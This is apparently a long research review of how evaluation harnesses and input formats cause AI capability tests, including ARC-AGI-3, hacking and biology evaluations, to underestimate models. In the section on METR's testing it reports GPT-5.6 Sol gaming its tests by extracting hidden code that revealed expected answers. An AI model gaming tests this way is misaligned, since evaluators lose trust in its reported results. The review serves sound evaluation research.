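The Provider Adapter scored about 63 points more than the Standard harness. Summarising the old turns instead of deleting them, while still inviting the model to take notes, closed 86% of that gap, even though the model saw none of its earlier private reasoning. When Lencevicius removed the invitation, the summaries closed only 43% of the gap. Adding the model's own reasoning closed the remaining 57%.

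The notes and the reasoning may therefore serve much the same purpose, since either can let the model reuse a rule it worked out in an earlier turn. A model that has one may need the other less. Lencevicius did not test a version with both, so the experiment can't confirm this.

Each score in the table comes from one run, and repeated runs can differ greatly. Lencevicius ran FT09 twice with the Standard harness and got 58.2, then 18.1. The score of 18.1 for FT09 without the invitation replaces a 71.4 from an earlier run, which ended when the model used up its output allowance on reasoning and returned empty summaries. Lencevicius raised the allowance for the rerun. If the earlier score were used, summaries without the invitation would recover 65% of the gap, and the model's own reasoning would add only 35%.

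The four games also exaggerate the usual effect, because they were chosen partly for having a gap of at least 20 points in ARC Prize's published results. Even so, R11L showed a gap of only 8 points this time. The broad result, that summaries and notes can recover much of the gap, is more reliable than the exact percentages. It suggests that ARC Prize could avoid much of the false negative with a harness that treats all models alike and doesn't depend on any company's private reasoning format.

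### When a forgotten fact can be looked up again

Deleting old messages does not always make a model fail. Lencevicius used a simpler test to find out when it does. The model sees a fact during a series of text-based steps and, many routine steps later, has to use it to choose one of ten options. By then, a harness that keeps only recent messages has deleted the fact. In some versions, the model can take an extra action to see it again.

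With the full history, gpt-6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, chose correctly in all 200 episodes of each kind. With only the recent history, it still got all 200 right when it could look the fact up. When it couldn't, it got 15 right, or 7.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 also got all 200 right when it could look the fact up, but it got none right when it couldn't, because it declined to choose an option.

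A model can't use a fact it can no longer see, but in this experiment, deleting a fact from the history did not reduce accuracy when the model could still look it up elsewhere. However, gpt-6-luna used 31% more tokens on the lookup and the final choice than it did with the full history.

When gpt-6-luna couldn't look the fact up, inviting it to take notes raised its success rate only from 7.5% to 28.5%. Its notes contained the fact in 21.5% of episodes, and it chose correctly in all of them. The weakness was in selecting what to write down, which is difficult when it isn't yet clear what will be needed later.

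In ARC-AGI-3, a model usually has to make extra moves to recover a fact it has forgotten. If it forgets what a key does, it can press the key again, but the move lowers its score and may change the board. A rule that took thirty moves to work out does not appear on the screen, so a model that forgot it would have to repeat the experiments, and the official limit on moves might end the run first.

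The lost history may matter more on later levels, where the model has more to remember. ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on the public games are consistent with this. On the first two levels, the model completed 83% of the levels it reached with the Standard harness and 94% with the Provider Adapter. From the fourth level on, it completed 58% and 84%. Lencevicius warns that each run stops at the first level the model can't complete, so these percentages largely reflect where the runs ended.

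### Number grids, pictures and written descriptions

The harness also has to represent the current board, often as text with one number per square, or 4,096 numbers for a full board. Banwait, an independent researcher, argued in November 2026 that this format is the main obstacle in ARC-AGI-3 and that models plan well once they can see the board properly.

A person needs about 10 moves to finish the first level of a maze game called ls20. Banwait gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the board in several forms. When the board was a grid of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 moves without finishing. With a picture, it finished in 12 to 24 moves, and with a picture and a written description of the layout, it finished in 12. When it could also write Python code, it finished in 6.

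That contrast rests on a single trial of one model on one level. One run might have gone badly for reasons unrelated to the format, as the repeated runs of FT09 show. It is also unclear how a single trial could produce ranges such as "12 to 24". The result justifies a proper comparison, but it can't show how much the format usually matters.

In a second demonstration, on a harder level of the same game, the model failed with pictures alone but finished in 6 moves after Banwait gave it a written explanation of the objects and rules. The explanation counts as help with the task, because working out the rules is most of what the game tests.

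Banwait also compared nine ways of presenting the opening boards of two games, using a 28-point marking scheme. The scheme covered questions such as which object the player controls, where the goal is and what a winning plan would be. A plain text description of the grid scored 3 points and the best presentation scored 25, but Banwait knew which presentation was which when marking them. The best presentation also included a program's guesses about each object's role, such as an 80% chance that a particular square was the player, so it supplied some of the answers the scheme rewarded.

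The program uses fixed calculations on the grid for measurements, such as how many steps away an object is. Its guesses about roles were much less reliable. Among games that Banwait had not used to develop the program, it correctly identified the object the player controls in only 6 of the 14 played with keys.

The difference was much smaller in a larger comparison. Banwait ran an agent based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, on all 25 public games. It scored 59.4% without the descriptions and annotated maps and 63.5% with them. Banwait ran each version only once, so chance could account for the four points. The agent could also run Python in both cases, so it had a way to analyse the board itself.

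*ARC-AGI-3* takes the opposite view, stating that perception and the format of the interface "are not limiting factors" for leading models. Its main example is Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0% on a variant of the game TR87 without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by researchers at Duke. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness.

The TR87 result shows that the interface did not make that game impossible for Opus 4.6. The format may still have had an effect, but the harness also included a strategy for playing, so this example can't separate the effect of the format from that of the strategy. The failure on BP35 is harder to interpret, because Opus 4.6 may have lacked the ability to solve the game, or the Duke harness may not have suited it.

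The SB26 result from Lencevicius is better evidence on this point. Gemini 3.8 Flash received the board as text throughout, yet its score rose from 5.4 to 100 when only the handling of old messages changed, so the text format did not prevent it from understanding that game. ARC Prize was probably right that leading models can read these boards as text, but its harness limited them by deleting what they had worked out.

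### Which score measures the model

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the score of 99.9%. Three days after ARC Prize published its results, the technology site The Next Web ran an article with the opposite emphasis, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026).

ARC Prize originally planned to give every model the same short instructions and no special harness. As *ARC-AGI-3* explains, the test is meant to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of the people who prepare it for these games. Human test-takers get no briefing either. Using one set-up also makes models from different companies easier to compare.

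OpenAI replied that every score also reflects choices about settings and software, so no set-up measures a model alone. It recommended testing models with the settings that its customers use. This favours OpenAI's products, but it is sensible for anyone who wants to predict how a model will perform in practice.

Chollet has criteria for which changes are fair, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses built specifically for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. He acknowledges "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considers this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

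This distinction is useful because it depends on whether someone who knew the test put part of the solution into the harness. Retained reasoning and compaction are permitted, since they were part of OpenAI's ordinary products and contain no knowledge of the games.

Testing models with different settings can favour one company, but so can using a common harness if it deletes something that only some models depend on. The Decoder notes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface without features that Anthropic's already had. The same article compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which is probably a semi-private score. The semi-private games are harder, so those figures don't show that Sol plays better.

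ARC Prize now reports both scores because they measure different things. The 62.7% score measures how well Astra plays when it can remember only what it writes down, while the 99.9% score measures how well it plays with the memory features its users normally have. The 62.7% score is much too low as an estimate of Astra's ability to learn an unfamiliar game.

Constantin's headline overstates the harness's effect. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with the same two features, even on the easier public games, so most of the difference between Sol and Astra must come from the models. The features let Astra use an ability that Sol had much less of.

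### Harnesses built for the games

Harnesses designed specially for ARC-AGI-3 raise scores even further. Several teams have tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, so the model and the games stay the same while the software around them changes:

| Harness | Main features | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Reasoning deleted, oldest messages cut | 13.3 |
| OpenAI's general settings | Reasoning retained, old messages summarised | 38.3 |
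| Schema | The model writes the rules as a program and plans with it | 95.4 |
| Tycho | Full record of play, and a program of the rules if the model wants one | 100 |

The Schema figure comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their system replayed any game that scored below 80, using more reasoning, and kept the better result. Some of the 95.4% therefore comes from second attempts. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, used one fixed configuration and one run per game, which makes their result easier to interpret.

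It is harder to say how much of the rise from 38.3% to 100% was hidden ability. Sol wrote the code and worked out the rules of each game, so it had those abilities. But the designers gave it tools, organised its record of play and chose a method that suits games with fixed rules, so they supplied part of the knowledge of how to solve ARC-AGI-3.

Newer models seem to need less of this guidance. Lehmann and colleagues tested four late-2026 models with several versions of Tycho, including one in which the model reasons about each move without building a program of the game. Every combination of model and version averaged at least 98.68% on the public games. All the versions included Tycho's record of play, so this doesn't show that the models would do as well with no special harness.

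NVIDIA (2026) claims an even larger gain, with its agent system raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 100% is NVIDIA's own figure for the public games. The 30% matches Opus 5's official score, which is probably from the semi-private games. If so, some of the 70-point difference comes from the public games being easier.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that gains from special harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games. It cites researchers who designed harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tried them on the rest. But Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of TR87, which is not one of those three, so this looks like a success on an unfamiliar game. The success did not extend to every game, since Opus 4.6 failed on BP35.

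Results from the competition, which uses undisclosed games, are mixed. Banwait's agent scored about 60% on the public games but only 16.5% in the competition, while Faisal reports that the winning system scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports that a system in which the model saves confirmed and rejected rules in files reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

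Specially built harnesses can therefore work well on games their designers have never seen. They are relevant to evaluators who want to know what a determined user could get from a model, even if they are unsuitable for comparing models' general intelligence. They also make it harder to identify the cause of a high score. One of Frieder's selected submissions switched after six hours of play to weights with further training, so evaluators can't tell from its score what the original model could have done with a better harness alone.

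## Tests of hacking and biological capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone cause harm, such as with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A false negative on one of these tests could lead a developer to release a model without the safeguards it needs. Researchers have documented several cases where changing the set-up greatly raised a model's hacking score, but there is much less evidence for biology.

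### How the tasks reach the model

Most hacking tests now work much like ARC-AGI-3. A harness passes the model's commands to a computer and returns whatever the computer prints, as text. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a typical set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model uses a Linux computer with common security tools to recover hidden text from a practice system. In other tests, the model also gets source code or a description of a known flaw, or it has to probe a website without seeing any code.

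Biology tests use more kinds of input. Some use written questions about why a laboratory experiment went wrong, sometimes with an image. Others include DNA or protein sequences as long strings of letters, or files describing a molecule's three-dimensional shape.

### Naptime and the memory-error tests

Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024) includes tests of whether a model can find and exploit memory errors in small programs. Every model did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

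The test gave the model a program's whole source file and asked for an input that would trigger the error. The model had to reply in a fixed format that left no room for reasoning, and it couldn't run the program. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought these conditions made the tasks unrealistically difficult. They repeated two of the tests with a system called Naptime, which let the model reason in writing, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. Each attempt could last up to 16 steps, and the system automatically checked whether the attempt had succeeded.

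The table gives scores, from 0 to 1, on the test of buffer overflows, errors in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory.

| | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
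| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Glazunov and Brand describe the improvement as up to twentyfold, comparing the 0.05 that Meta published for GPT-4 Turbo with a perfect score over ten or more attempts. Extra attempts explain little of the gain, though, since GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 on its first attempt with Naptime. In the repeated runs with the original prompt, every success was partial, earning half marks for an input of about the right length.

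Most of Naptime's additions gave the model extra help rather than changing the form of its input. The debugger and Python are tools, and the extra steps and written reasoning let the model do more computation. The code browser changed how the model received the code, but the original prompt had already included the whole file. Glazunov and Brand did not test these changes one at a time, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

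They did test one change of wording separately. Like the original prompt, theirs at first didn't mention that the model had to exploit a memory error. When they added a sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. The tools were the same, so the lower score was a false negative caused by wording alone. The added sentence was the same for every program, so it contained no analysis of any of them. It did indicate what kind of solution to look for, but a real attacker would already know that.

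On the second test, in which the model had to make a program crash, part of the gain came from better marking. Memory errors don't always cause a visible crash, so Glazunov and Brand added a tool that detects them more reliably. They also removed an unintended easy solution from some of the programs. On the corrected test, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.12 with the original set-up, 0.26 with the error detector and 0.32 with both the detector and Naptime, all on one attempt. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly worse with Naptime than with the detector alone, falling from 0.27 to 0.22 and from 0.22 to 0.19 respectively. A richer interface can add auxiliary task demands of its own. Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models have trouble using several tools in sequence, which may explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop.

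Meta's low scores did not hide a model that was dangerous in practice. Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed substantial progress before they would affect the daily work of security researchers, but they worried that a test this restrictive might also miss a real breakthrough. METR's guidelines (2024), published a month before Meta's tests, recommended that evaluators at least let a model reason, see the output of its commands and have some way to manage long tasks. METR described this advice as informed guesswork, but the Naptime results support it.

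### From single commands to larger actions

An attack on a company usually involves many computers. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers. The model attacked each network once by typing ordinary shell commands and once by choosing from five larger actions, such as scanning a network or moving to another computer, which conventional programs carried out. Each method had five trials per network, and the model succeeded if it reached at least one important target in any of them. It succeeded on 3 networks with shell commands and on 37 with the larger actions.

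The form of the input appears from the logs to have caused some of the failures. In the shell version, everything the computer printed stayed in the model's input. In one run, 108 commands produced 54,000 tokens of history, and a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths. Singer and colleagues think this clutter made it hard for the models to keep to a plan. Their system, Incalmo, instead stored what a model discovered in a database that the model could search. When they removed access to this database and a related planning service, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks out of ten, depending on the model.

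Much of the remaining gain probably came from expert knowledge built into the programs behind the larger actions. For example, the program for moving between computers looked up known flaws and chose a way to exploit them. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 had to do the work of all these programs itself, it failed on all three networks tested.

Another version of Incalmo replaced the five large actions with 19 smaller ready-made ones. Ten models tried it on ten networks, and none succeeded on any of them. The smaller actions came from the same library, so a lack of working commands can't explain the failures. The larger actions must also have reduced the planning the models had to do. Anthropic, which worked on the project with Carnegie Mellon University, notes that the researchers built some of the tools with these networks in mind.

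Still, the model had to choose its targets and recover from dead ends. In a later comparison using a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 3.5 could reason about strategy when the toolkit handled the details, but lacked the technical knowledge to work without it. The newer Sonnet 4.5 completed the simulation with only standard tools in two of five trials. But without the toolkit, it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks in Anthropic's tests.

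The score of 3 out of 40 fairly measures what Sonnet 4 could do with a shell and a good prompt, but it greatly underestimates what an attacker could do with the same model and better software. Singer and colleagues have published their code, so an attacker would no longer have to invent such software.

### Lost history and larger budgets

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) provides the clearest parallel with ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.5 did better on the company's own cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, when the harness used compaction to summarise old messages. This is good evidence of hidden ability for the same reason as in the games. OpenAI concludes that a harness without compaction would underestimate some models.

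A higher token limit can have a similar effect without any change in the input. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models on two cyber ranges. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest limit. A low score from a short run may therefore be due to the token limit rather than the model or the harness.

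Other comparisons change the model as well as the interface, so they cannot isolate the interface's effect. In an earlier study by the research organisation RAND, people with AI tools almost never solved the harder hacking challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which solved each one in under an hour. The agent could run commands itself instead of advising a person, but it also used newer models. Either change could account for much of the difference.

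### Laboratory images and sequences

There seems to be no clean public comparison of how models answer the same dangerous-biology questions in different forms. The nearest is *LABBench2* (2026), which tests ordinary biology research. It gives models DNA and protein sequences in the prompt or as attached files, or has them retrieve the sequences themselves. GPT-5.2 Pro's score with attached files was artificially low because its programming interface did not accept the right file types. A reader who didn't know this might have thought the model was worse at biology than it was.

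*LABBench2* also found that models handle long, exact sequences unreliably, even in fairly simple tasks, and recommends giving them specialised sequence tools. The tokenizer could be part of the problem, as it was with letter counting, but the results don't separate its effect from other causes.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol vary widely in form. The table lists four of them, with the thresholds OpenAI uses as warning signs.

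| Test | What the model receives | What it has to produce | Score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Text, sometimes with an image | Every true statement from a list | 55.5% | 31% |
| Published lab procedures | Text | A short answer | 43.5% | 54% |
| Unpublished lab procedures | Text | A short answer | 48.0% | 36.4% |
| Packaging of viral vectors | Labelled protein sequences with numerical summaries | Predictions, with Python available | 0.529 | 0.600 |

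OpenAI reports one combined score for the virology test's questions with and without images. That matters little here, because Sol scored well above the threshold. But if a model scored 25%, nobody could tell from the total whether it knew too little virology or misread the images.

The questions about published procedures were originally multiple choice. OpenAI changed them to short answers because that format is harder and more realistic, and Sol scored below the threshold on the new version. Sol might have done better with a list of options, but the options would have given it clues that someone working in a laboratory would not have. The experts whose scores set the threshold also took the short-answer version. Sol's low score is therefore not obviously a false negative.

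In another biology test, whether a model passed depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. GPT-5.4 scored 65% on questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the threshold of 80%. Its score rose to 83.8% when OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct. That adjustment is generous, because the model would probably have got some of those questions wrong. But marking them all as wrong confuses unwillingness to answer with ignorance, and a user who found a way round the refusals might get more correct answers than the 65% score suggests.

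A false negative would matter most in OpenAI's three tests of biological design. OpenAI uses them to check for Critical, its highest risk level, and Sol scored below the threshold on all three. One is the viral-vector test in the table. In another, the model must pick which of several proteins will bind to a target, using files of their predicted three-dimensional structures. In the third, it must propose changes to a DNA sequence 3,000 letters long. The structure files and numerical summaries probably help the model more than raw letters would, so OpenAI seems to have removed some obvious obstacles. But it reports each test in only one form, so we can't tell whether another form would have raised the scores.

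### How the AI Security Institute looks for hidden ability

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes how its researchers should try to bring out a model's best performance. For example, to test whether a new harness reveals more hacking ability, they would first choose a baseline, such as the same model with a plain command line, decide how to analyse the results, and run a small pilot study.

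The researchers then fix any egregious failures in the set-up, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try prompting techniques until they run out of promising ones. This step should catch failures such as a rejected file type. The protocol also warns against data leakage. If the researchers adjust their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score, the improvement may not carry over to new tasks. They report the results in a standard format, including the changes that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

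The institute also considers who might misuse the model. Attackers differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. These differences help define what a realistic user could do, and therefore which forms of input and tools a test needs to cover.

According to the institute, research has found that good elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. But the institute says that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so evaluators can't keep using one set-up. Its summary of the protocol covers prompts, tools and agent software, but doesn't mention changing the encoding or modality of a task. An evaluator could follow every step in the summary and still show a laboratory figure in only one form.

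### What METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol

Outside evaluators depend partly on developers for the information they need to set up a model well. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and reports that OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning, answers to a questionnaire about risk, and a guide for outside assessors on setting up the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. METR does not define "railfree", but the word suggests a version with fewer built-in refusals.

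The guide and the raw reasoning both make a false negative less likely. An evaluator can learn from the guide which settings the model needs, and from the reasoning whether a failed run began with a misunderstanding of the task or the tools. But an evaluator who relies on the guide may not find improvements that OpenAI has missed. In its playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to treat Codex as a minimum, so that they run at least one test through software that customers use.

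METR wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The main difficulty was that Sol often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. For example, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of what Sol can do.

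METR believes that the prompts in a harness and the exact wording of a task's instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. If evaluators mark cheating as failure, a prompt that encourages it will lower the score even when the model could have solved the task honestly. METR did not measure the size of this effect for Sol.

METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review its post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

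### What developers disclose

OpenAI's playbook says that reports should describe the harness, the tools, the budget and the number of attempts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, published a month later, follows this advice unevenly. The card explains what information the model received in each hacking test. It also reports that OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in one benchmark because of technical problems, and that the security company Irregular used its own harness. But it says little about the harness for the capture-the-flag tests, except that the model can use it to run tools and commands.

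OpenAI says in the card that it tried various prompts and harnesses, and it calls the results a lower bound on what the models can do. But the card does not give the scores from the different set-ups side by side, so readers can't tell whether the results were stable or whether one harness did much better than the rest.

Seemingly minor details of how a test is run can make scores hard to compare. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran it five times per flaw with what it calls reasoning continuity, presumably another name for retained reasoning. Anthropic ran it three times per flaw, with a limit of 300 turns, and used two versions of the harness. One version added messages telling the model to finish when it was near the limit, or to keep going if it stopped too early. Because both companies disclosed these choices, readers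 can see that a difference between their scores might come from the test setup rather than the models.

### Direct evidence and inference from harmless tasks

Hacking and biology tests provide direct evidence for some causes of false negatives but not for others:

| Possible cause | Evidence from hacking or biology tests | Evidence from harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or layout | One added sentence raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 | Separators changed multiple-choice scores |
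| Lost history | Compaction improved GPT-5.5's results on cyber ranges | Harness features raised ARC-AGI-3 scores |
| Marking | An error detector raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.12 to 0.26 | Better marking raised scores on science questions |
| Tokenization | Models handled long sequences unreliably, for unknown reasons | Commas and separated letters improved arithmetic and counting |
| Pictures | No direct comparison | Models solved puzzles as digits but not as pictures |

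None of these cases involves a developer releasing a dangerous model because a badly chosen input form hid its abilities. The hacking results show that this could happen, since a single test can miss most of what a model could do for a capable attacker. Naptime and Incalmo produced the largest gains, but they also gave models tools and expert software, so those gains are poor estimates of the effect of input form alone.

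The argument that tokenization and image input affect tests of dangerous capabilities relies mainly on analogy with harmless tasks. The analogy is reasonable because a model uses the same tokenizer for a DNA sequence as for a harmless string of letters, and the same vision encoder for a laboratory image as for a coloured grid. A weakness in either could therefore also affect dangerous tasks.

The size of the effect may differ in these tests, though. In many hacking and biology tests the model can run Python, which would let it count or compare the letters in a sequence without reading them one by one. Images are harder to replace with text, because a description of a laboratory image may already contain the diagnosis the question asks for. Dangerous tasks can also require specialist knowledge that the model would still lack if the form of the input changed. The most direct way to measure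 the effect would be to give one model the same virology questions twice, once with the images and once with neutral written descriptions of them, and publish both scores.

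## How to tell a format failure from a missing ability

When a new form raises a model's score, the old form may have hidden an ability. It is also possible that the new form left the model less of the task to do, or that the evaluator tried so many forms that one did well by luck. The table compares the main cases so far with these possibilities in mind.

| Study and task | What the first form hid | What raised the score | Did the change add information? | Evidence for a hidden ability |
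|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Strouse, long sums | Which digits belong in the same column | Commas placed from the right | No | Strong |
| Zhang, Cao and You, counting letters | The separate letters | Separators and a running count | It spelled out the string | Strong for counting, none for spelling |
| Land, coloured grids as text | Which squares are neighbours | Rows of values instead of lists of coordinates | No | Weak, with no score for each layout |
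| Su and colleagues, multiple choice | Where each example ended | A line naming the separator | Not about the answers | Moderate, as some scores stayed unstable |
| dynomight, chess in a chat | The unbroken game record | Three examples, and repeating the moves | Very little | Moderate, after much trial and error |
| Sun and colleagues, pictured word problems | Little, but the model reasoned less | Copying out the text before solving | No, as the model did the copying | Strong for one model, reversed in another |
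| Beger and colleagues, pictured grids | Exact colours and positions | Digits | No, but the model no longer had to see | Strong for reasoning, none for vision |
| OpenAI, ARC-AGI-3 games | Earlier reasoning and the oldest moves | Retained reasoning and summaries | Only what the model had seen or written | Strong, and ARC Prize later found a large gap for another model |
| Glazunov and Brand, memory errors | The goal of the task | One sentence stating the goal | Some, though an attacker would know it | Moderate, from one model |
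| Singer and colleagues, simulated networks | The plan, under pages of command output | Larger ready-made actions | Yes, expert programs | Weak, as the programs did much of the work |

The evidence is most convincing where researchers also tried a similar change that should not have helped, as Singh and Strouse did when they placed the commas by counting digits from the left. Few of the other studies had such a control.

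### Four ways a form can hide an ability

Most of these cases involve one of four mechanisms, and each tends to produce different errors.

When a tokenizer splits the input in the wrong places, mistakes cluster at the token boundaries, as GPT-3.5's did at the fourth digit, and moving the boundaries eliminates many of these mistakes. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the tokenizer is a less likely cause.

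A layout can lose its structure when someone writes it as a string. Here is a small maze, where `S` is the start, `E` is the exit and `#` is a wall, followed by the same maze on one line:

```
S.#
#..
##E

S.##..##E
```

A step down leads to the character directly below in the upper version, but to a character three places to the right in the lower one, where the model has to know how wide the maze is. This should cause more mistakes with moves up and down than with moves left and right. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than for the others, because Land did not report a score for each layout and Banwait's maze comparison was a single trial.

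An unfamiliar template is a layout that the model rarely met in training, such as a prompt that ends in a space or a chess game split into chat messages. The input still contains the information the model needs, so a few solved examples often help. Evaluators can also create an unfamiliar template by accident if they misconfigure the chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's messages from the model's. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, warns that this can make a model perform worse. It recommends checking a few early results against published scores and investigating any large difference.

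Lost history affects only tasks with several steps. The model starts well, then repeats experiments or reopens settled questions once the harness has deleted the record of them. If the model succeeds when it sees the deleted fact again, the missing history caused the failure.

Pictures do not fit neatly into this scheme, because a model can misread them or, like Qwen3-VL-8B, read them correctly but reason too little.

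### A diagnostic procedure

The first clue is often a score that does not match the model's other results. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed.

Records of failed attempts can suggest a cause but cannot confirm it. ARC Prize blamed poor reasoning after reading replays from earlier models, but OpenAI later reran the test with a different harness and showed how much deleted history could matter.

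Suppose a model solves only 10% of mazes written on one line. An evaluator could look for the cause with these six checks:

| Check | In the maze example | If the model does well | If it does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encode the task reversibly | Put each row on its own line | The first form probably hid an ability | Another form might still work |
| Have the model read the input back | Ask what is in row 2, column 3 | It can read the form, so look at its reasoning or its answers | The form is probably part of the problem |
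| Set an easy task in the same form | Use a maze of the same size without walls | It can use the form for simple work | The form or the instructions may block even simple work |
| Give partial credit | Count the correct moves before the first mistake | It has part of the ability, and the place where it fails may show why | There is no sign of the ability in this form |
| Add a few worked examples | Show three solved mazes | It had probably misunderstood the layout or the expected answer | Unfamiliarity is a less likely cause |
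| Repeat with fresh tasks | Compare both forms on new mazes | The gain is probably real | The gain was probably luck |

A re-encoding is reversible if a program can turn the new version back into the old one. Reversibility ensures that no information was lost, but the new version could still contain extra help.

A comparison between two forms of input should use the same questions in both. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's first comparison, the English questions were easier, so their model's 17.5-point lower score in Greek could not be attributed to reasoning in Greek alone. When they used the same questions and changed only the language of the reasoning, the difference shrank to 1.4 points, well within chance.

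Asking a model to copy out its input can give misleading evidence about whether the format caused a failure. Qwen3-VL-8B could copy out problems shown as images that it failed to solve, so an accurate copy does not show that the format is harmless. An inaccurate copy may only mean that copying is hard, so short questions about the input work better than asking the model to reproduce all of it.

The easy task should require less reasoning but have an input of the same size. If the evaluator shrinks a maze from 30 rows to three, a success might mean only that the model can handle short inputs.

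Partial credit can show which stage fails, as it did when Beger and colleagues marked rules and grids separately. Separately marking the replies that follow the requested answer format also helps. One of the Greek-trained models from Kirouane and Petrocheilos scored 83.3% in maths, against 92.9% for the Qwen model it came from. Among replies with the requested answer line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. Almost all of the deficit lay in replies without the line, though those replies may also have been to harder questions.

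A better test is to repair the format and see whether the score recovers. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this by further training their Greek-trained version of gpt-oss-20b. On commonsense questions, the share of replies without the answer line fell from 83% to 26%, but accuracy barely moved, from 53.7% to 53.3%. The missing line therefore does not seem to explain much of the drop from the original model's 63.2%, although the extra training may have changed other things too.

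Worked examples can teach both the format and the task. To limit this, the evaluator can use very easy examples that show how to read the maze and write the answer but not how to avoid dead ends.

If the model reads the input correctly and handles easy tasks, but still fails the test when it is given in several familiar formats with examples, a missing ability is the more likely explanation.

### When the new form gives away part of the answer

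Someone redrawing the maze might shade the dead ends for clarity. The drawing would still be accurate, but the shading would reveal much of the solution. A new format can also add less obvious clues. In ConceptARC, for example, writing the colours as digits gave them an order.

One control is to give both forms of the test to a weaker model that probably lacks the ability. Suppose that shading the dead ends in a maze raises the strong model's score from 10% to 80%. If the weak model's score also rises, from 5% to 75%, the shaded mazes probably require little of the ability. If the weak model stays near 5%, the strong model must be using some ability that the weak model lacks.

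This control is useful but not decisive. The weak model may also have an ability that the test misses, and Hu and Frank found that demanding formats tend to lower small models' scores more than large models' scores. A subtle hint might also help only a model strong enough to understand it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's first-attempt score hardly improved with Naptime, which suggests that the system did not simply give models the solutions, unless the tools lowered the model's score.

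Evaluators can check for leaks more directly by giving a model only what the new form added. If the model can find the route from the shading without seeing the walls, the shading contains the answer. Evaluators can also change a feature that should not matter, such as which digit stands for which colour. If the gain disappears, the model may have been relying on an accidental clue.

### The best of many formats

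Evaluators trying to avoid false negatives can instead credit a model with an ability it lacks. METR warns in its guide to testing autonomous abilities that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly dismiss some of its failures as easy to fix. Trying many formats can also lead them to overestimate it, even when none of the formats hints at the answer.

Imagine a model that guesses at random on 100 questions with four options each. Its expected score is 25%, with a standard error of

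√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points.

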